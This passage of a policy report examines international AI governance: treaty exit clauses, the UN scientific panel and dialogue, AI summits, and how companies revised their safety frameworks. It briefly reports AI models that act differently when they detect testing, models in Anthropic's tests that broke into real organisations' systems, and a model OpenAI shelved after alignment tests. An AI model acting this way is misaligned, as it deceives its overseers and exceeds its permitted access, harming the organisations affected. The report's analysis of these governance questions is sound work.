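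The choice between the two approaches matters less than whether the United States and China want limits. They could negotiate limits without a framework, and neither design will make them accept limits they don't want. A framework is most useful when governments are worried enough to meet but not to commit. The ozone convention came with a mandate to negotiate a protocol and a target date for it, and an AI convention could copy that without any of the more ambitious mechanisms.

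### How the designs compare

The ozone protocol is included below because it shows what the same features looked like in a treaty that worked.

| | Council of Europe convention | Hybrid convention | Convention with safety protocol | Ozone protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry threshold | Five ratifications, three from Council of Europe members | Left open | A core group first, everyone later | Eleven states with two thirds of consumption |
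| Voting | COP sets its own rules; amendments need every party | Left open | A council sets risk thresholds, voting rule left open | Two thirds can tighten limits, with a majority in each group of countries |
| Review interval | First report within two years, then periodic | Possible deadlines for protocols | Continuous updates of risk levels | At least every four years |
| Reach to companies | Each state chooses | Market access depends on meeting standards | Licences for developers, users and computing providers | National limits backed by trade restrictions |
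| Exit | Any time, with three to four months' notice | Left open | Left open | After four years, with a year's notice |

The conditional treaty would intervene most directly in companies, since its auditors could interrupt development. The Council of Europe's convention is the only AI design discussed here with a complete set of procedures, and it constrains companies the least. The more ambitious plans give the most detail on institutions and little on voting, even though a council that can ban a system needs a rule for when the country that wants to build it objects.

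### Leaving an AI treaty

Exit clauses deserve more attention than these proposals give them. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued that easy exit can encourage governments to join a treaty and accept deeper commitments, because they can leave if things go badly. But it also means other members can rely less on those commitments.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The notice period did little to stop North Korea, but building the bomb took time, so other governments had years to respond.

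AI could leave the other members much less time to respond. A country that already owns the chips could prepare a training run during its notice period and start on the day it left. Since a run takes weeks or months, the country might have a more capable model before the others had agreed on what to do. This hardly matters for the Council of Europe's convention, which sets no limits to escape. A treaty that banned large training runs would need a longer notice period, with inspections continuing until the last day. It might also require a departing member to give up chips or models it had received through the treaty, although a copied model is much harder to take back than a shipment of uranium.

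A treaty that pauses AI development also needs a rule for ending the pause. Under the conditional treaty, development resumes when the auditors judge the risk acceptable, but that judgment depends on tests that may not be good enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would keep its limits until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, and someone has to decide when that is. Requiring every member to agree would let one cautious government keep the ban in place indefinitely, while leaving the decision to a single great power would let it end the ban whenever that suited its interests.

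## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI, and neither was created by a treaty. The General Assembly created both through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. By July 2026, the panel had published a report and governments had met in Geneva to hear it. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature almost a year before the resolution, had one ratification by then.

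A General Assembly resolution can set up a body quickly because no government has to ratify it. It also covers every UN member, as the Universal Periodic Review of human rights does, so a government can decline to take part but has nothing to withdraw from. However, the resolution that created the panel and the dialogue doesn't legally require governments to report to either, and there is no parent treaty to which states could add a protocol. The Assembly can also close both bodies with another vote.

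### Forty experts and two days a year

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They are to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter briefs on topics they choose. Their job is to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives them no mandate to test models themselves and no power to demand documents from companies. Their work may not cover military uses of AI.

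More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, picked 40, some of them from the private sector, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian deep-learning pioneer, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. UN staff support the panel but do not review or approve what it writes.

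The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report's main finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time they have good evidence it may be too late to act on it. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

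*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. But it is hard to present evidence without recommending policies. The preliminary report calls a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which is close to a recommendation.

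The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The two diplomats who chaired the session wrote a summary in which they identified four areas of emerging convergence. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. No government had to agree to this wording, so it commits them to even less than a conference declaration would.

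Before the session, the organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. At a private discussion they organised later that month, several policy specialists called Geneva a partial success because it gave many developing countries their first real chance to shape the subject. Others found the talk abstract.

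The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly will also review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies, and may then decide whether they continue. Until it does, the Dialogue has only the New York session ahead of it. Under the resolution, the UN must support both bodies from existing resources and donations, although it is already short of money.

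### The climate panel as a model

The resolution's phrase about being policy-relevant without prescribing comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. The IPCC isn't a treaty body either, and it predates the climate convention. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its chapters. Government delegations then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend the session and can refuse changes that contradict them.

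Line-by-line approval gives the summary unusual authority because a government that has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science later, though it can still refuse to act on the findings. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a climate conference from "welcoming" the same report. A government can also leave the process, as the United States said in January 2026 it would.

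Approval also removes content and takes time. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that governments had cut almost three quarters of the text summarising the chapter, because each delegation struck out whatever made it uncomfortable. The IPCC's last full round of reports ran from 2015 to 2023, and an AI assessment on that timetable would describe models no longer in use. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months, according to the UN panel.

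Some individual cases offer good evidence that the IPCC's reports changed policy. The panel's first report came out in August 1990, and the General Assembly opened talks on a climate treaty that December. A week after the 2018 report, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the national target, and by the following June it had made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. The target in the Dutch Urgenda case also came from the IPCC. In each case, though, somebody with legal power was already looking for a number or a reason to act. The IPCC's overall effect is hard to measure because no one can observe a world without it, and emissions kept growing through most of its history.

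*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a collection of case studies edited by Ronald Mitchell and others, found that an assessment has influence when its users think it is relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and fair to people like them. Government approval helps most with fairness. The UN's AI panel tries to achieve fairness through its membership, which spans every region. But it lacks a user with a decision to make. It presents its report to a two-day discussion, whereas the ozone treaty's panels advise a meeting that can vote to tighten limits.

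### A faster report without government approval

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI only, is older than the UN's assessment. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, 2026), the latest full edition, appeared in February with contributions from over 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. The representatives can comment on drafts, but the experts have full discretion over the content. Like the other two, the report makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

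Even a yearly report proved too slow, so two short interim updates came out in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and their risks and the other on safeguards. A plenary that had to approve each update could hardly have met twice in six weeks.

| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 |
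| Final say on the text | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair and expert writers |
| Pace | A full round every five to eight years | Yearly, with briefs in between | Yearly, with interim updates |
| Subject | Climate change | All non-military AI | General-purpose AI |

The Safety Report's speed has somewhat reduced its political weight. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, and governments lose nothing by ignoring text they never approved. Bengio leads both the Safety Report and the UN panel's report, and the panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central claims, including one about how much safety depends on the goodwill of companies. Agreement between the two reports therefore does not amount to two independent findings.

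### A deadline from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, weeks before leaving office at the end of December, Guterres asked governments "to develop within the next year" a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes the request and calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models.

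The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of developing countries. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The chip pools are the more concrete of the two requests, which fits the priorities governments stated before Geneva.

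The next day Guterres told the UN Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also said that AI companies must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had already asked for common baselines in Geneva in July. Their content is still undecided, and a baseline could be a set of tests that every developer runs before release, or only a shared list of dangers.

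The Security Council is the only UN organ that could make such baselines binding quickly. In 2001 it ordered every country to criminalise the funding of terrorism, and the order needed no ratification. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, and Guterres was speaking in an open debate, where the Council had no decision to make.

Governments could probably write a resolution listing principles by his one-year deadline of November 2027, but not a treaty with inspections. After deciding in September 2024 to create the panel and the Dialogue, they took eleven months to settle the terms of these two bodies, which have no powers. He set the deadline in Bridgetown with five weeks left in his job, before governments had chosen his successor, whereas in 1985 governments themselves set 1987 as the target for an ozone protocol.

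### Who wants the UN in charge?

The Trump administration has objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent, according to the Inquirer. The panel can't give orders, so the first objection is about what it might lead to. The United States still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth, and two of the panel's 40 experts are American.

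China supports a central role for the UN. It gives up little by doing so at present, because the UN requires nothing of Chinese companies, and its support lets Beijing present itself as the more cooperative power. A request to let outsiders examine its strongest models would be a better test, but no UN body has made one.

The US and Chinese governments may agree on more than their speeches suggest. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that in May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Such a deal could do more for frontier safety than the Dialogue, but it would exclude other countries. The specialists convened by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific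 problems.

Smaller states have the strongest reasons to want the UN involved. Guterres said 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and companies have shaped the existing rules and often sidelined what poorer countries need. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes how many of these countries depend on systems they neither build nor fully control, and have to choose between closed American models and downloadable Chinese ones.

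In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mottley whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. The switch would let Barbados stop using a model that runs on the company's servers, but it wouldn't stop an agent sent against the bank from abroad or work on models already downloaded. Barbados is also a small customer, so it would need many other countries to insist on the same term. Speaking by video, President Macron of France similarly suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration from earlier that month, to get access to markets.

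### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to set it up in Shanghai. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China had ratified the agreement by November and that its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

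WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but it emphasizes development. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements on what they stress. Sovereignty, development and openness raised the score, while rights and safety lowered it. WAICO's plans scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's panel and dialogue zero. This scale treats safety as the opposite of development, so a body that stresses both scores the same as one that stresses neither. The draft is more useful on membership. Most Western-led bodies expect members to share certain values, while WAICO would admit any sovereign state.

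The draft also recorded whether each body had a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. WAICO had one of the five in June, before the signing. Specialists at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised called WAICO more of a public relations exercise, with no Western members and few African ones. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models anyone can download.

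Villalobos and Maas had worried about rival treaties of roughly this kind, one on safety and one on sharing benefits. Competition could do some good, because if WAICO offers training and computing power, Western governments that want developing countries to support safety rules will have to offer something too. The danger is forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one body's demands turns to another body with easier ones.

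For now, states have little to gain by choosing between the UN and WAICO, because neither demands anything burdensome. States can also join several groups at once. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in June, and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The choice would start to matter if a UN framework required independent tests of frontier models. China could then point to WAICO as proof that it already cooperates on safety, and countries that rely on Chinese models might accept that. Most of WAICO's other founding members have no frontier developer, so their choice of forum affects politics more than the training of frontier models.

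### When the evidence belongs to the companies

Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide from a mountain in Hawaii without relying on oil companies, but the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no comparable independent source of data. By the panel's count, private companies built 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. These companies decide on training data, safeguards and release. They also largely design the safety tests for their own models and set the thresholds at which a result counts as dangerous. The panel says that, despite some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

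The reviewers who missed the danger at Fukushima were in a similar position, because the crucial calculation was in the operator's files. An AI committee has the further problem that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a company can share its results in good faith and still mislead the experts.

National agencies have somewhat better access to the evidence. American companies have agreements that let a federal testing centre evaluate models before release, and a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days of early access. The UN panel sees only what such agencies publish. It would learn more from laws that force companies to disclose information publicly. California's law on frontier models makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, although their incident reports go to the state confidentially.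 Because the panel has no powers of its own, it depends on binding laws made by others for much of its evidence.

Some useful work doesn't require a company's permission. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little digital text, and anyone with ordinary access to a model can test for this. Just before the Bridgetown summit, the panel published a brief encouraging countries to run such tests in their own languages. A health ministry could use the results to decide whether to trust a chatbot, but not to judge whether the next frontier model could escape human control. The panel also plans a brief on which governance instruments work. Legislators could use that more directly than another survey of risks, but the panel admits that there is little evidence so far.

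## AI summits and the promises of AI companies

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023. At the second, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling the worst risks of their models. Researchers have since scored those plans and tracked how the companies rewrote them, so the UN panel can draw on at least one well-documented case for its planned brief on which governance instruments work.

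The summits are the closest thing AI has to a conference of the parties, but they have no treaty, members, permanent secretariat or voting rule. The host government chooses each summit's subject.

### Four hosts, four agendas

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and limited it to the dangers of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But by the end of that year, the British and American institutes had published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

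South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. Ministers also promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, but had none to announce there. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, written after the Paris summit, still lists as open questions how to measure a threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

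France called its summit the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include AI's energy use and tools for less common languages. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, though Britain objected that it was too vague about global governance and national security. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) found the discussion distinctly anti-regulation and compared the summit unfavourably with the first climate COP, which opened talks on binding limits years before scientists had reached a strong consensus.

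India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in a developing country, and it concentrated on access, skills and economic growth. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, backed its declaration. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, did raise safety. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* records his figures for AI incidents in the media, which rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. But the new promises companies made in New Delhi were about publishing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

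Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and can either put the Seoul promises back on the agenda or ignore them. Unlike the climate conference, the summits have no fixed cycle for returning to earlier pledges, and two hosts in a row moved on to other subjects. The wider agenda did bring in governments left out of the Bletchley summit.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

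The sixteen companies included the leading American developers, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to give public reasons for any change in their approach.

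A promise to abandon a product is unusual for any industry. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The companies agreed only to explain how outsiders are involved in scrutiny, "if at all". This arrangement closely resembles the Paris Agreement's pledges without the expert teams or the compliance committee.

Three of the sixteen already had frameworks. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind released its own four days before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in 2024 that only these three frameworks had all the elements it examined. By March 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks, and four more companies had signed the commitments. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the week or so before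 the Paris summit opened on 10 February, and xAI released a draft that day.

That is a fairly clear deadline effect. But IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were missing from METR's list, and nothing happened to them. A year and a half later, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found only twelve developers with a framework, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, never signed.

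### How good are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

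Most of the companies also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development. Several measure the risk from their own models relative to what competitors have released, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. It is fairer to compare companies with what AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

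In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on evidence that they had acted on an earlier set of promises, which most had made in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and scores ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

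Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have been careless or may keep its security arrangements secret. They also could not tell whether the promises had changed what any company did. They noted that the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. The governments in Seoul did not set one up either, a year after the first companies signed.

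Legislators have tried to hold companies to their summit promises. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. The company had released a version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published the details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The dispute ended there, whereas a summit with a review procedure could have asked both sides for evidence.

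### Promises rewritten

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for dangerous automation of AI research, but a later version mentioned only acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found that, between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

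The most important change came in version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in 2026, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for what competitors are doing. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length, which the Seoul text also requires. No summit or government had a procedure for objecting to the change.

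*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes this kind of erosion to competition, since rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety. That is plausible, but companies may also have made some changes because of what they learned from trying to apply their first drafts.

The 75 percent figure also leaves out the 173 new commitments Zhu counted. Together, the new and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber the weakened ones, by about 250 to 230. A third of the new commitments came from a single document, Meta's 2026 revision. These counts also treat every commitment as equal, though a promise to pause development probably matters more than several about record-keeping. Still, companies made many new promises while loosening many of their old ones.

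Zhu mainly examined whether companies admitted to the changes. Readers could not have identified 64 percent of the material changes from the company's own account of them by a strict standard, or 30 percent by a lenient one. Companies were more likely to keep quiet about weakening a commitment (70 percent on the strict standard) than about strengthening one (52 percent).

xAI published no explanation for its four revisions, which looks like a straightforward breach of the Seoul promise to explain. Zhu relied heavily on language models to classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

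### Reports to the OECD

The G7 has tried to supply some of the reporting that the Seoul commitments lack. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited companies to answer 39 questions about how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, on subjects such as risk testing, security and internal governance. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants.

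In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, which started the process, and seven from the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7. Chinese companies could not take part because the scheme is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that have accepted the OECD's AI principles.

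The reports are hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and in about a third of them, companies referred readers to earlier answers instead of answering each question. Some companies wrote as AI developers and others as users, and several marked multiple questions "not applicable".

Nobody checks the answers against what a company does. The OECD publishes them in full and analyses them, but warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. That may meet resistance, because when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, the people they consulted raised objections.

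There is little evidence that the reports change anything. Bogen and colleagues collected 110 survey responses, interviewed some of the people involved, and concluded that companies get some internal benefit from writing a report. Writing one can get departments that rarely talk to each other to agree on what the company does. But no study has compared companies that reported with similar ones that did not, and even that comparison would have selection bias, since careful companies are more likely to volunteer.

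The OECD opened a second version in 2026 to attract a wider range of organisations, including more that deploy AI without developing it. This should bring in more reports, but they won't be any harder to write.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text cites the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process as groundwork. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Sakana AI. The list was still open, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone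 and the UK but omits Sakana AI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless joined the discussion.

Parts of the Paris Call go further than Seoul. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, two stages that the Council of Europe's AI convention largely leaves out. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format.

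The wording on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise by carrying on as before. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing news of serious incidents.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak. It sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines. The lack of deadlines may matter more, because the deadline was the part of the Seoul commitments that most visibly worked. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it would be a better place to find out whether they will accept such norms.

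### From promise to law

Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected legislation to follow. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Laws did follow, and quickly compared with treaties.

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires the developers of the most capable models to have a safety and security framework. Signing is optional, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the binding duties in the AI Act. Most of the large Western developers signed, although xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. California passed its law on frontier models, SB 53, that September.

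| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish it |
| Changes to it | Give public reasons | Review it yearly; send updates with a changelog within five business days | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Outside evaluation | Explain the role of outsiders, if any | Generally required, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
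| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

Two more American states have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Seoul, the companies did not promise to undergo such audits.

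The drafters seem to have drawn on the summits mostly indirectly. The AI Act requires the EU to take international approaches into account when it draws up codes. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned, also chaired the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing systemic risk. But in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the European Parliament had already voted for the underlying duties to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks.

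California's legislators had also started early. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made large developers write and follow a safety protocol. Wiener argued that the bill would only require the big labs to do testing they had already promised, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature's findings in Wiener's second bill, SB 53, described safety frameworks as an established best practice among major developers and complained that their reporting was uneven. The legislature credited the industry with that practice, though the summit had helped to create it.

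At least in California, companies are now legally bound mainly to have a framework and follow it. The state does not set the thresholds, so a company can comply with the law even if its framework is weak. Fines for breaking their own rules might encourage companies to promise less, though Zhu's data show no sign of this so far. In three revisions from before the California law took effect, 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 percent in five revisions from afterwards. However, the share of changes that companies failed to identify rose from 60 to 67 percent, despite the new duty to publish a justification. Eight revisions are too few to say much about either trend.

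### What the summits can take credit for

The summits' most likely achievement was getting Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI to publish their frameworks. Each company had publicly promised to publish one by a set date and did so within days of that date. EU and California laws would probably have required them to write something similar by 2026, so the Seoul summit may have brought the frameworks forward by about a year. It may also have made those laws easier to pass, because companies could hardly argue that writing a framework was impossible when twelve of them had done it.

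The Seoul summit cannot have caused the frameworks that came before it, though the Bletchley summit may have played a small part. Shortly before Bletchley, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a collection of optional practices for companies. OpenAI published its framework less than two months later, but it may well have been working on one already.

The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes. The signatories of the Paris Call now want the network to help make test results comparable between countries. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

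The larger changes in company conduct in 2026 had other causes. That summer, OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

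OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), about a week after the Paris Call. But Altman had promised them two months earlier, so the Paris Call had little to do with them.

The same September, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Holding back an unsafe model is close to what the companies promised in Seoul. But OpenAI had a framework before the summit, and by 2026 it also faced binding law in Europe and California. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for a way to slow automated AI development. Any of these could explain the decision, as could a wish not to sell a model that deceives its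 users.

The frameworks may still have helped companies respond to the incidents. A company that has written down its thresholds and employs people to test for them can react faster than one that starts from nothing. If so, the Seoul summit deserves some indirect credit for the response of companies that wrote a framework because of it. This effect is hard to test because the developers that never signed are mostly Chinese and answer to different laws and a different public.

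## What separates tightening from stagnation, and whether frontier AI fits

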